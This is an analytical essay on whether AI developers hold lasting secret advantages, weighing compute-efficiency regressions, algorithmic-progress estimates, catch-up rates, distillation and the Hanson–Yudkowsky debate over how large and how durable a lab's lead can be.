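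After allowing for compute, period and developer, surprisingly large differences remain between individual models. Among major developers' models, one at the 90th percentile of efficiency gets 41 times as much out of its compute as one at the 10th percentile. A company whose efficiency varies that much between models can hardly have a single secret that it applies to everything it builds. Some of the spread must come from specialization and fine-tuning, and some from errors in the compute figures.

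The regression also detects only lasting advantages, because it gives each developer one value for the entire two and a half years. If a company made a discovery and rivals copied it six months later, the benefit would show up partly in ε and partly in the period effect. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that ε contains such innovations. Their 14% therefore measures persistent differences between companies and could miss a series of valuable but short-lived secrets.

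### The data cannot say whether OpenAI has a secret sauce

The same conversion can be applied to the ends of each developer's confidence interval. The ranges below run 1.96 standard errors either way and hold the compute slope fixed at 0.789:

| Developer | Effect | Standard error | Efficiency compared with small developers | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.412 | 0.070 | 61× | 41× to 92× |
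| Microsoft | 1.407 | 0.086 | 60× | 37× to 99× |
| OpenAI | 0.805 | 0.692 | 10× | 0.2× to 550× |
| Anthropic | 0.740 | 0.663 | 9× | 0.2× to 380× |
| Google | 0.627 | 0.198 | 6× | 2× to 19× |
| Meta | 0.535 | 0.278 | 5× | 1× to 23× |
| DeepSeek | 0.282 | 0.224 | 2× | 0.6× to 8× |

OpenAI could be anywhere from five times less efficient than the small developers to 550 times more efficient, so the estimate can't show whether it has better methods than its competitors. The range is so wide because OpenAI had few models in the sample, and they used vastly more compute than the small developers' models. Estimating what a small developer would have achieved with OpenAI's compute requires extending the regression's slope across that whole gap, so a small error in the slope becomes a large error in the developer effect.

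The comparison also depends on which models are included. In the full sample, OpenAI is about twice as efficient as Meta. When Mertens and colleagues ran the regression on just the 61 largest models from major developers, the slope fell to 0.467, and the same calculation makes OpenAI about 31 times as efficient as Meta. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the developer of Grok, stay within a factor of three of one another in both versions. That would be good evidence against a large secret at any one of them if their training compute were public, but it isn't, so the study relies on estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai. If these estimates were partly based on how well each model performed, the companies would look about equally efficient even if they weren't.

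Nvidia and Microsoft had the clearest advantage, but they specialized in small models and were not competing for the most capable one. Microsoft trained its Phi models largely on text written by larger models. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a larger model and training the result to imitate the original. Mertens and colleagues count these teacher models as part of a developer's technology, but they do not count the compute used to train them. They list 10^21.4 operations for Minitron, which for 4 billion parameters means only about 100 billion training tokens. Some of the sixtyfold efficiency therefore comes from compute that the same company or another one had already used to train the teachers.

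The baseline has a similar problem. Most of the 809 models come from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, and 770 of the models there derive from 211 base models. A small developer that fine-tuned one of Meta's models can appear in the data with Meta's compute and much of Meta's know-how. This would make small developers look better than they are and shrink the measured advantage of major developers.

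### Testing the claim about the frontier

The study's best-known finding is that compute explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. This is a different quantity from the 32% above. For the highest-scoring model in each period, Mertens and colleagues added up the estimated contributions of compute, period, developer and model, and calculated the fraction that came from compute. Compute's share was 77% for Meta's Llama 2 70B in the first period and 88% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in the last. The share depends on the amount of compute used as the starting point. The published figures fit a starting point of about 10¹⁸ operations, and a higher one would make compute's share smaller.

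The change between the two models avoids that problem. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds. By the study's estimates, compute added 2.9, more than the whole gain, because it grew about 5,000-fold. Shared progress added an estimated 0.7 and the change of developer 0.3, while GPT-4.5's own inefficiency subtracted 1.3.

This result depends on the assumption that GPT-4.5 used about 4 × 10²⁷ operations. OpenAI has not published a figure. The assumed number is eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which came out several months later, and Epoch labels its estimate speculative. If GPT-4.5 used a tenth of the assumed compute, the contribution from compute falls from 2.9 to 2.1.

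Mertens and colleagues knew that these estimates were weak, so they repeated the analysis without them and again found that compute contributed most. The top model at the end was then DeepSeek-V3, with a score of 73.2%. But they put its training compute at 10^25.8 operations, which is what the 6ND rule gives for all 671 billion of its parameters. DeepSeek-V3 uses only 37 billion on each token, and counting only those gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, 18 times less.

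| Comparison | Rise in log-odds | Part due to compute |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, as published | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| The same, with the slope for large models | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Llama 2 70B to DeepSeek-V3, as published | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| The same, counting only the parameters used on each token | 1.8 | 0.5 |

(For DeepSeek-V3, the study's appendix prints a total rise of 2.5, but the two scores imply 1.8.)

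Compute explains all of the improvement in the first row and about a quarter in the last row. The corrected figure for DeepSeek-V3 may also explain why DeepSeek looks so inefficient in the developer estimates. If the study counted other mixture-of-experts models the same way, it understated the efficiency of every company that builds them.

The study's finding that compute contributed the most is more reliable. It held with a different curve, finer time periods or a mathematics benchmark, and the Shapley shares barely changed with finer periods. But those checks all use the same compute figures. It seems safe to say that nobody reached the top of MMLU-Pro in this period without a great deal of compute, and that compute's estimated share of 80% to 90% is unreliable.

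Reasoning models are a bigger omission. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten of them, including o1, because the data do not show how much compute they use while answering. When the researchers included them, progress at the frontier depended less on scale. The main sample therefore leaves out the most important new method of the period and ends just as the rest of the field was adopting it.

### Most of the measured gains came from two public methods

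Before this study, researchers mostly measured shared progress without trying to separate the developers. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the standard reference, covers 231 models from 2012 to 2023. It finds that the pretraining compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. That is a reduction by a factor of nearly three each year and about 22,000 over the whole period.

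That total doesn't show which methods were responsible. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out by removing improvements from a small modern transformer and measuring how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements reduced compute by less than a factor of two. Their savings also overlapped, so although multiplying the individual savings gave a factor of 21.7, the full set of improvements, including the move to the transformer itself, reduced compute by a factor of only 7.9.

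The team found the missing factor of thousands when it varied the scale of its experiments. It compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly poor loss, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. The transformer's advantage grows with the compute budget, so a small experiment greatly understates the advantage in a large training run.

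Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023:

| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Replacing LSTMs with transformers | 352 |
| Training smaller models on more text, as Chinchilla did | 3.7 |
| All the other changes combined | 2.6 |
| Total | About 3,360 |

The first two rows make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Up to 2023, the largest identifiable gains came from a couple of big insights, much as Yudkowsky expected. But Google and DeepMind published those insights, so any lab could use them.

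The numbers are much less certain than the table suggests. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the estimates extrapolate from those results across roughly five orders of magnitude of compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) quotes an earlier total of 6,930, about twice the revised one. The 2024 paper also looked for methods whose benefit grows with scale and found almost none in its data on real models. The revised total is still too small by a factor of 6.5 to match the 22,000 figure, which could be due to better data, many small improvements or errors in either estimate.

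If a method's benefit grows with scale, a lab with more compute gains more from the same published idea. An analyst who assumes that each method gives every lab the same proportional gain will then mistake the effect of compute for a difference in skill. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) makes a related criticism of the usual practice of attributing any progress that compute does not explain to better algorithms. In the extreme alternative it considers, a better algorithm does nothing for a developer who lacks the compute to exploit it. The regression by Mertens and colleagues has the same weakness, although they checked whether the compute slope had risen over time and found only a small increase that could easily be chance.

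Whether efficiency appears to improve can also depend on the reference model. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but they have a constant twofold advantage over ordinary transformers and so do not improve relative to them. A company's lead depends on the methods its rivals use today, so a large gain over the models of 2012 is not evidence of a lead.

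### Better data may matter more than better algorithms

The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues did not test training data. In the Epoch AI essay *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho asks how the total efficiency gain could be so large when model designs have changed so little. Ho thinks the compute needed for a given capability now falls about tenfold each year. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out nearly six years earlier, yet the two have broadly similar architectures.

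Ho thinks much of the explanation is data. Developers used to train on lightly filtered web pages, but now they filter heavily, choose the mixture carefully and add text written by other models. Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that this makes the term "algorithmic progress" misleading. In a small experiment, *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han compared six years of improvements to model design, from GPT-2 to the open model OLMo 2, with the improvement in public training text over the same years. They found a larger gain from the text, but warn against concluding that work on model design hardly mattered.

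Data is also the area where methods are most likely to stay secret, because even developers that publish their full architectures seldom release their training text. But a rival can collect a model's answers, which reflect some of that text, and this may be why distillation is so attractive to companies that are behind.

Reasoning training accounts for the other large gap in these studies. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the first reasoning models' gains were equivalent to about ten times more pretraining compute, though the models used more computation per answer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold each year. At that pace, a rival without the method would need log 10 / log 5 ≈ 1.4 years, or 17 months, to make up the tenfold difference with compute alone. DeepSeek took 4.3 months, which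 is far too short to have caught up that way.

### Why a known capability gets cheaper so quickly

Estimates of yearly progress differ widely, partly because they measure different things. Some measure how much improved methods help the leading developer reach a level of capability that nobody has reached before. Others measure how quickly the compute needed to reach an existing level falls, which matters more to followers.

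Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, were mainly interested in the frontier. They described a model's capability as

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

where b measures the quality of the methods and data. To find k, they looked at families of models that share one recipe and differ only in size, so that compute is the only thing that can explain a difference between them. They had enough data for only three families, all from Meta's Llama series, and the average k was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. The three families gave central estimates of 4, 5 and 20, with a full range of 1 to 50. The researchers left out distilled models, because a student's training compute does not include its teacher's.

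Aaron Scher measured how quickly followers' compute requirements fall in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works. He set a series of capability levels on the Artificial Analysis index, tracked the least compute any developer had used to reach each one, and fitted a line to these records. From 2023 to 2025, the required compute fell by a factor of 16 a year at the median level, and by about 60 a year in an average that weighted the levels by how informative he judged them.

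Several things make the followers' rate higher:

- A follower can train on the answers of a model that has already reached the level. The leader has no stronger model to learn from, except perhaps one of its own that it has not released.
- A follower already knows that the level is achievable, so it wastes less on methods that fail.
- The first developer to reach a level usually cares more about getting there than about economy. Later ones can aim for the same result at the lowest cost.
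- The calculation compares the first model to reach a level with the most efficient one that anybody has built since. With many developers trying, the best of them will look good even if the typical developer has improved only a little.

The last two reasons can produce absurd results. Epoch AI gives Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet a score of 142.0 on the ECI and estimates that it took 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations to train. DeepSeek's improved R1 came out three months later, scored 142.2 and used 4.0 × 10²⁴, about an eighth as much. DeepSeek had finished pretraining the underlying model before Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so if Epoch's estimate for the closed model is right, the difference shows only that the two companies used very different amounts of compute at about the same time. Treating it as three months of progress would imply that the compute needed to reach a given score falls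 by a factor of several thousand a year.

Scher's results have the same weakness. His estimates for individual levels range from a factor of 2 to a factor of 30,000 a year. In the discussion below *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a reader objected that the method was too sensitive to be reliable, and that it started from models like Grok 3, whose developers had used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficiency. When Scher removed Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, the weighted average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16. He agreed that later models may also be better prepared for the benchmarks. Overall, he expected a factor of 20 a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

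The size of the rate matters a great deal to a follower. The last column shows how long a developer with a fixed budget, one-tenth of what the leader spent, would have to wait before it could reach the leader's current level:

| Source | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute needed | Wait with a tenth of the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023, reconstructed from experiments | 2.1× | 37 months |
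| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | About 3× | 25 months |
| Ho and colleagues | Frontier models, without distilled ones | 6× | 15 months |
| Epoch AI | Ho's best guess for all training | 10× | 12 months |
| MIRI, median | Existing levels, 2023–2025 | 16× | 10 months |
| MIRI, weighted average | Existing levels, 2023–2025 | 60× | 7 months |

Other sources do not narrow the range much. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a guess of about 4× a year from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and an estimate of 3× based on the falling price of using models. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, gives the range as 3× to 60×.

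Several of these estimates also assume that every laboratory has equally good methods at any given time. In the 2024 paper, Ho and his coauthors treated the quality of methods as depending only on the date. The economist Parker Whitfill pointed out that this could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times lower. Ho calls this objection potentially devastating. If the laboratories with the best methods also tend to have the most compute, a simple analysis cannot separate the effects of the two on their models.

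### DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4

DeepSeek-V3 is an example of how one company could match an earlier model with less compute. It came out in December 2024, 21 months after GPT-4, and scored 133 on the ECI, compared with 126 for GPT-4. Training it took 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a sixth of Epoch's central estimate for GPT-4.

If the two models were equally capable, the compute requirement would have fallen by a factor of about 2.8 a year. But DeepSeek-V3 scored seven points higher on the ECI. If we match the ECI to the capability scale that Ho and colleagues used and apply their average k, seven points correspond to roughly another factor of five or six. The total reduction in compute is then a factor of 30 to 40, or seven to eight a year, which is close to their estimate for the frontier and well below Scher's for followers.

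DeepSeek did not need to know how OpenAI had built GPT-4. By late 2024 it had the Chinchilla results on balancing model size and training data, much better data filtering, some ChatGPT answers in its web text, and a mixture-of-experts design that it had refined over several models and described in public. The sixfold reduction in compute cannot be divided among these sources. It also depends on Epoch's estimate of GPT-4's compute, and the low end of Epoch's interval is 2.6 times lower than that estimate. At the low end, DeepSeek-V3 would have used two-fifths as much compute as GPT-4.

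Even a large saving of this kind did not put DeepSeek in the lead. OpenAI had released the full o1 earlier the same month, and Epoch AI gave o3-mini, o1's smaller successor released in January, a score of 141.6. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can use most of the same published methods, and they have more chips.

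## What short lags show about hidden insights

DeepSeek-V3 matched GPT-4 although OpenAI never published how it had built GPT-4. Many people take cases like this as evidence against the idea that hidden insights drive AI progress. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If a few deep insights that only one developer knew had driven progress, that developer would have kept a long lead.
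2. No developer has kept a long lead.
3. So insights of that kind have not driven progress.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but it covers only insights that are both deep and hidden. Progress could still have come from a few deep insights that everyone knew.

### Depth and secrecy are separate questions

In 2008 Hanson listed conditions that let the best competitor in a field get far ahead of the others (pages 12 to 14 of Hanson and Yudkowsky). One was "lumpy design", in which quality depends on a few crucial choices instead of many small ones. Leaks and shared standards reduce the lead by helping competitors copy the best design. Yudkowsky agreed with every item and added a few of his own. By these criteria, a short lead can mean that the insights were small or that they spread quickly.

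In the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky also wanted to separate whether a far more powerful kind of machine is possible from whether one project would get it first (page 454). He complained that Hanson kept switching between claiming that nobody could make such a leap and claiming that many groups would make it together (page 456).

Google published the transformer, which Gundlach and colleagues estimate accounts for most of the measured efficiency gains up to 2023. If researchers had discovered ten more insights of that size and published them too, the lags would have been just as short. Yudkowsky would then have been right that intelligence depends on large insights, but wrong about who would control it.

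A calculation shows how much each kind of evidence should change someone's beliefs. Suppose someone initially gives a 50% chance that progress came from a few deep insights and, independently, a 50% chance that the important methods stayed secret. That makes four equally likely cases. In the table below, the middle columns give the probability of each observation in each case, and the last two give the person's new beliefs after that observation alone. The probabilities are invented for illustration.

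| Observation | Few, secret | Few, shared | Many, secret | Many, shared | Belief in "few" | Belief in "secret" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals match the leader within about a year | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 42% | 31% |
| Two methods account for most of the measured gains | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 88% | 50% |
| A leading developer credits many small improvements | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 36% | 50% |

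The four probabilities for short lags add up to 2.6, and the two "few" cases contribute 1.1 of that, or 42%. Short lags are fairly likely even with many secrets because, as Hanson points out, each team may have thirty insights the others lack. So short lags change the belief about secrecy a good deal and the belief about the number of insights only a little. The other two observations affect only the belief about the number.

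Multiplying the three rows, which treats them as independent, gives 74% for "few" and 24% for "secret". But the second row relies on experiments with very small transformers. Someone who trusts them less might replace 0.7 and 0.1 with 0.5 and 0.25, which lowers "few" to 45% and raises "secret" only to 30%. With these numbers, lasting secrets remain unlikely whether or not one trusts the experiments, but the conclusion about deep insights depends on them.

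### How large a lasting secret could be

The premise that a secret brings a long lead also depends on the size of the secret, since a small one brings only a short lead. Companies with much less computing power provide a useful test. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), and OpenAI's advantage was even larger. If Anthropic also had much better methods, those companies should have been very far behind.

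Suppose the compute in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year and better methods add the factor of six that Ho and colleagues estimated. Effective compute at the frontier then grows thirtyfold a year. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would show this relation between its lag and the leader's remaining advantage in methods:

advantage from methods = 30^(lag in months / 12) / 10

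| Lag | Gap in effective compute | Leader's advantage from methods |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3.1× | 0.3× |
| 6 months | 5.5× | 0.5× |
| 8 months | 9.7× | 1.0× |
| 12 months | 30× | 3.0× |

The difference in compute explains all of an eight-month lag. For the lag to be only four months, the follower would have to get about three times as much out of its compute as the leader does.

The leader's methods could be better than this suggests for two reasons. Companies use much of their compute to serve customers and run experiments, so their largest training runs may differ by less than a factor of ten. If the factor is three, an eight-month lag is consistent with a threefold advantage in methods. A follower that distills the leader's model also gets some of the benefit of the leader's methods without learning what they are. The calculation therefore limits only the advantage that remains after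 distillation, and the secret methods may have given the leader a larger one originally.

### An insight can be hard to find and easy to copy

A lag measures how long the second developer took, knowing that the goal was achievable. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, reportedly says inventing something is about 100 times harder than catching up, according to Frontier Voices, a site that collects statements by AI leaders. The number is surely rhetorical, but a four-month lag is consistent with it, because an idea might take the whole field ten years to find and one competent team a few months to copy.

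A lead built on many practical details may last longer than one built on a single brilliant idea, which is the reverse of what the argument from short lags assumes. During the 2011 debate, an audience member suggested that one key idea leaks more easily than a large body of connected knowledge (page 486). The idea behind o1 can be stated in a sentence, which is to reward a model for chains of reasoning that end in correct answers. Reuters had reported roughly that much before OpenAI released anything. By contrast, nobody could have told Meta's engineers in a sentence how to keep OPT-175B's training run stable.

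Hanson answered that small insights leak too (page 485). Rivals also work out their own details while they wait, as Meta did. But if Hanson is right that small insights leak, lags should be short whether insights are large or small, so short lags can't help decide between his view and Yudkowsky's.

Rivals might also find the same insight independently. Suppose five rivals are looking for it, and each would need 24 months on average, with the same chance of success every month. The first would succeed after 24 / 5 = 4.8 months on average. So a lag of under five months could follow a discovery that would take a typical lab two years.

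After o1-preview, however, four rivals released reasoning models within about four months. With five independent searches of this kind, the fourth success would take 24 × (1/5 + 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2) ≈ 31 months on average, and the chance of at least four successes within 4.3 months is about 0.3%. Some of these models were weaker than o1, but independent luck is still a poor explanation for the cluster. The developers were probably reacting to the same news, had already started on similar work, or both. In either case, the short lag is better evidence of how ready the field was than of how deep the idea was.

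### Leads that the public cannot see

The premise that no lab has kept a long lead is based only on the models outsiders know about. Even among those, GPT-4 led for about 19 months, counted from the end of its training, and some people would call that long.

Recent lags would be misleading, though, only if the hidden gap were much larger than a few months of testing. A company that held back models two years better than anything on sale would be losing customers to rivals while the public lead changed hands every seven weeks. It would also need chips and staff on a scale that suppliers, cloud providers and departing employees would notice. No public evidence suggests a gap of that size.

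A gap of several months is easier to hide and could grow. Once a model is most valuable for doing research inside the company that built it, the company has less reason to sell access. The time between releases would then be weaker evidence of who is ahead.

### The 2008 predictions, fifteen years later

In 2023 a blogger went back through the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate and scored its predictions. For each one, the blogger asked which man's followers would have been more surprised by what happened next:

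| Question | Who did better |
|---|---|
| Would Cyc, a huge hand-written database of facts, lead to capable AI? | Yudkowsky, who thought it had almost no chance |
| Would AI arrive before computer copies of human brains? | Yudkowsky, by a little |
| Would AI systems be able to share what they had learned? | Hanson |
| Would improvements to one system spread to others? | Hanson |
| Would AI need enormous computing power? | Hanson |
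| Would AI need the knowledge people have built up? | Unclear |
| Would simple designs work across many fields? | Unclear |
| Would progress come from many small insights? | Unclear, leaning toward Hanson |

The blogger concluded that Hanson probably did slightly better overall. The clearest miss was Yudkowsky's guess that a mind about as capable as a person's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even one from 1996 (page 257).

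The questions about sharing are the most relevant to lags. Yudkowsky expected even two AI systems of the same design to form such different concepts that their thoughts would be "effectively written in a different language" (page 278). Hanson expected designs to converge, and they have. Almost every developer now uses transformers, so an improvement to that design can help with text, speech and images.

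Some readers of the scoring thought Yudkowsky deserved more credit, because developers usually train a new model from scratch and can't take a fact that one language model has learned and insert it into another. Averaging the parameters of two models can combine what they know, but apparently only if both started from the same partly trained model. These readers have a fair point about parameters, but the internal differences Yudkowsky described didn't prevent distillation, because the models all write in human languages.

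Another reader imagined giving researchers in 2008 either a shipment of modern chips or the paper that introduced the transformer, and thought the paper would have taken them further. Later experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the paper would have helped less than the reader thought, because the transformer's advantage is much smaller at low compute budgets. But without the paper, researchers would have run designs that made poor use of the chips.

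### A bet about GPT-4, and what Llama 3.1 did to it

On the number of insights, the blogger cited Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who told the podcaster Lex Fridman in an interview that GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3 came from a hundred or so small things. Altman knew how OpenAI had built GPT-4, but he had a commercial reason not to draw attention to any single idea, and a description of how engineers spent their time doesn't show which changes mattered most. Epoch AI's central estimate is that GPT-4 took 67 times as much compute as GPT-3, and that increase may have mattered more than most of the other changes.

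One reader replied that the first system to reach a new level is often full of awkward fixes that later developers find they can do without. The reader made a prediction that outsiders could check: within two to three years, someone would match GPT-4's performance and efficiency with very simple code, and the best description of its difference from GPT-3 would be "0 to 2 concrete insights that improved things".

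Meta released Llama 3.1 405B about a year later:

| Part of the prediction | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|
| As good as GPT-4 | Yes: it beat a newer version of GPT-4 on 14 of Meta's 16 tests |
| As efficient with compute | Uncertain: it used between 0.9 and 4.6 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 |
| Very simple design | Mostly: an ordinary dense transformer with small changes |
| At most two new insights since GPT-3 | Depends on what counts as an insight |

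The Chinchilla result is the one clear insight that separates Llama 3.1 from GPT-3. Training on human preferences could be a second, although researchers had published early versions of it before GPT-3. The changes to the transformer were minor. By this account, the reader who made the prediction was right.

But Meta mainly credited data and scale, and the work on data took many small decisions. Its researchers cleaned and mixed the text, and also generated artificial examples for programming and tool use. An engineer who had to repeat all this would probably side with Hanson. So the model fits both descriptions, depending on whether one counts the ideas in its design or the decisions needed to build it.

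DeepSeek-V3 came out five months after Llama 3.1 and used about a sixth of the training compute Epoch estimates for GPT-4, so it probably met the condition on efficiency. But its mixture-of-experts design was less simple than Llama 3.1's. Neither model clearly passes every part of the test.

Both managed without OpenAI's unpublished methods. This is stronger evidence about secrecy than about the number of insights, but it is limited because Meta may have used more compute to make up for methods it lacked.

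### A forecast that secrets would widen leads

In June 2024, a month before Llama 3.1, the former OpenAI employee Aschenbrenner (2024) predicted in *Situational Awareness* that close competition was about to end. He argued that open models were good only because their makers could still use published methods. In a passage quoted in *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” Don’t Include Open Source AI*, he wrote that nearly all algorithmic progress now happened inside the leading laboratories, which had stopped publishing it. He expected "far more divergence ahead" over the next couple of years between laboratories, between countries, and between closed and open models.

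Part of Aschenbrenner's reasoning was that developers were running out of new text to train on, so more compute alone would help less and a laboratory would need new methods to keep improving. In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of the same work, he wrote that American companies protected these methods no better than an ordinary software company protects its code. He thought these methods would clearly be the country's most important defense secrets within a few years.

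Three months later, OpenAI released o1-preview, which used almost exactly what he had described, an unpublished method that improved results without a larger pretraining run. DeepSeek matched it on mathematics in 4.3 months.

By June 2026 the two years were over, and the results were mixed:

| Where Aschenbrenner expected leads to widen | What happened by mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| Between leading laboratories | Little sign of it: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta were within about two months of one another |
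| Between closed and open models | A modest increase on several measures since January 2025, but still well under a year |
| Between the United States and China | Much the same as for open models, because the best open models were mostly Chinese |

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that a group of forecasters published in 2025, made a similar assumption. In it, the leading company starts to widen its lead over its nearest rivals in late 2025 because it is better at finding new methods and producing training data. In reality, different companies kept taking the lead that winter.

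Aschenbrenner could reply that his forecast assumed the laboratories would keep their secrets, and that they failed to because they never adopted the security he recommended. Yudkowsky made a related point in 2011, in response to Hanson's argument that firms try to keep secrets and fail. He said firms could succeed if they spent more money, and gave the National Security Agency as an example (page 485). Hanson asked why firms didn't do so already. One answer is that secrecy slows firms down and loses them recruits and customers, but a government might accept those losses. Short lags among companies that publish papers, sell access to their models and lose staff to each other are therefore weak evidence about how quickly rivals would match a closed government project.

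Even a government can fail to keep technical secrets. The Manhattan Project hid the atomic bomb from most of Congress but not from Soviet spies. The Soviet Union still didn't test its own bomb until four years after the first American test, partly because it had to produce the plutonium. An AI developer that stole a rival's methods would have a similar problem if it lacked chips.

### Whether the next insight would behave like the last

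Past lags can predict future ones only if future insights resemble past ones. Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, argued about this in late 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarizes the exchange. Christiano expected AI to transform the economy gradually, because he thought anyone who can build an impressive machine could have built a slightly worse but still useful one a little earlier. He predicted that the world economy would double within four years before it ever doubled within one, though he put the chance of a faster change at about one in three.

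Yudkowsky answered that some inventions depend on a key insight that rivals lack. The Wright brothers built the first airplane that flew, and they didn't do it by giving a failed design four times the wingspan. The atomic bomb was also a new kind of weapon rather than a larger version of an old one. He expected the first AI that can transform the world to come from a similar discovery.

If Yudkowsky is right, the lags from GPT-3 to Kimi K3 are weak evidence about the model that matters. Before the discovery, AI companies would compete much like companies in any other industry, and he accepted that he and Christiano would often forecast the near future by extending current trends. Short lags therefore don't count much against his view, but nothing that has happened so far gives it much support either. Christiano pressed him on this and offered to bet on almost any measurable trend. He also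 thought that Yudkowsky overestimated how far DeepMind led everyone else.

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed most about AI that improves AI. In 2008 Yudkowsky had added "recursivity" to Hanson's list, meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work (page 15). A laboratory whose model is a good researcher could use it to build a better one and extend its lead. According to Astral Codex Ten, Christiano replied that a model that is mediocre at improving AI will come before one that is great at it. Rivals would then have mediocre ones too, and the leader's advantage would start small and grow.

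The effect so far appears to be small. The essay *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI makes engineers at the leading laboratories about 1.6 times as fast, but AI progress as a whole only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Engineering is only part of the research, and progress also depends on computing power for experiments. A simple formula shows what such numbers would do to a lead:

extra lead per year = 12 months × (leader's speedup − rival's speedup)

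| Leader's speedup | Rival's speedup | Lead gained each year, in months of progress at the unaided pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2× | 1.15× | 0.6 |
| 1.2× | 1× (no help from AI) | 2.4 |
| 3× | 2× | 12 |

A difference of 0.05 would be too small to notice among the other causes of lags. In the last row, the leader gains a full year of ordinary progress on its rival every year. That scenario would look much more like Yudkowsky's prediction. No lag measured before 2026 could rule that scenario out.

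A leading lab that sells access to its best research tool speeds up its rivals too, so their speedups stay close to its own. *My picture of the present in AI* speculates that Anthropic's public models may help outside engineers more than OpenAI's internal models help OpenAI's own, and that staff at Google DeepMind may use Anthropic's models. The gap in the last row becomes much more likely if the leader stops selling access.

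### What a lead of a few months is worth

Hanson said in 2011 that a lead means little until one compares it with the speed of everything else. A year is a long time if the economy doubles every month (page 484). For AI, one possible yardstick is the length of task that a model can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that this length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In 2026 Anthropic and AISI each put the doubling time at about four months. A lead then amounts to

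ratio of task lengths = 2^(lead / doubling time)

| Lead | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.2× | 1.4× |
| 4 months | 1.5× | 2× |
| 7 months | 2× | 3.4× |
| 12 months | 3.3× | 8× |

GPT-4's 12-month lead amounted to a factor of 3.3 at the older pace, and a seven-month lead amounts to slightly more at the pace of 2026. A shorter lag therefore doesn't necessarily mean that followers are closer in ability. An open-weight model that trails by seven months may be as far behind as OpenAI's rivals were in 2023 and early 2024.

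A factor of two may not matter much commercially. Hanson doubted that being twice as good at one thing usually brings a large advantage, because customers care about many things at once (page 489). Yudkowsky mentioned a study in which factories differed fivefold in productivity and the least productive still took ten years to close (page 488). A slightly weaker model can also win customers by being cheaper, as several open-weight models have.

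For some dangerous tasks, a twofold difference in the task length a model can handle could decide whether it succeeds. AISI's simulated attack "The Last Ones" is a 20-hour task. If task length were a reliable guide, a model that can handle 20 hours of such work would complete the attack about half the time, and one that can handle only ten would usually fail. The second model's developer would catch up four months later. In the meantime, defenders could use the better model to find and fix weaknesses if its developer gave them access.

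A cautious leader can delay a release for extra testing by at most the same four months without losing first place. Each month of delay forgoes about 19% growth in task length, since 2^(1/4) ≈ 1.19. Among developers of closed models, the lead is closer to two months, so even a short pause could let a rival take first place.

If AI speeds up research until capability doubles every month, the value of a lead will depend on what holds the followers back. A rival that needs four months to obtain chips would be four doublings behind, a factor of 16. A rival that mainly has to write code and run experiments could also use AI to work faster. If that shortened its delay from four months to one, it would be one doubling behind, a factor of two.
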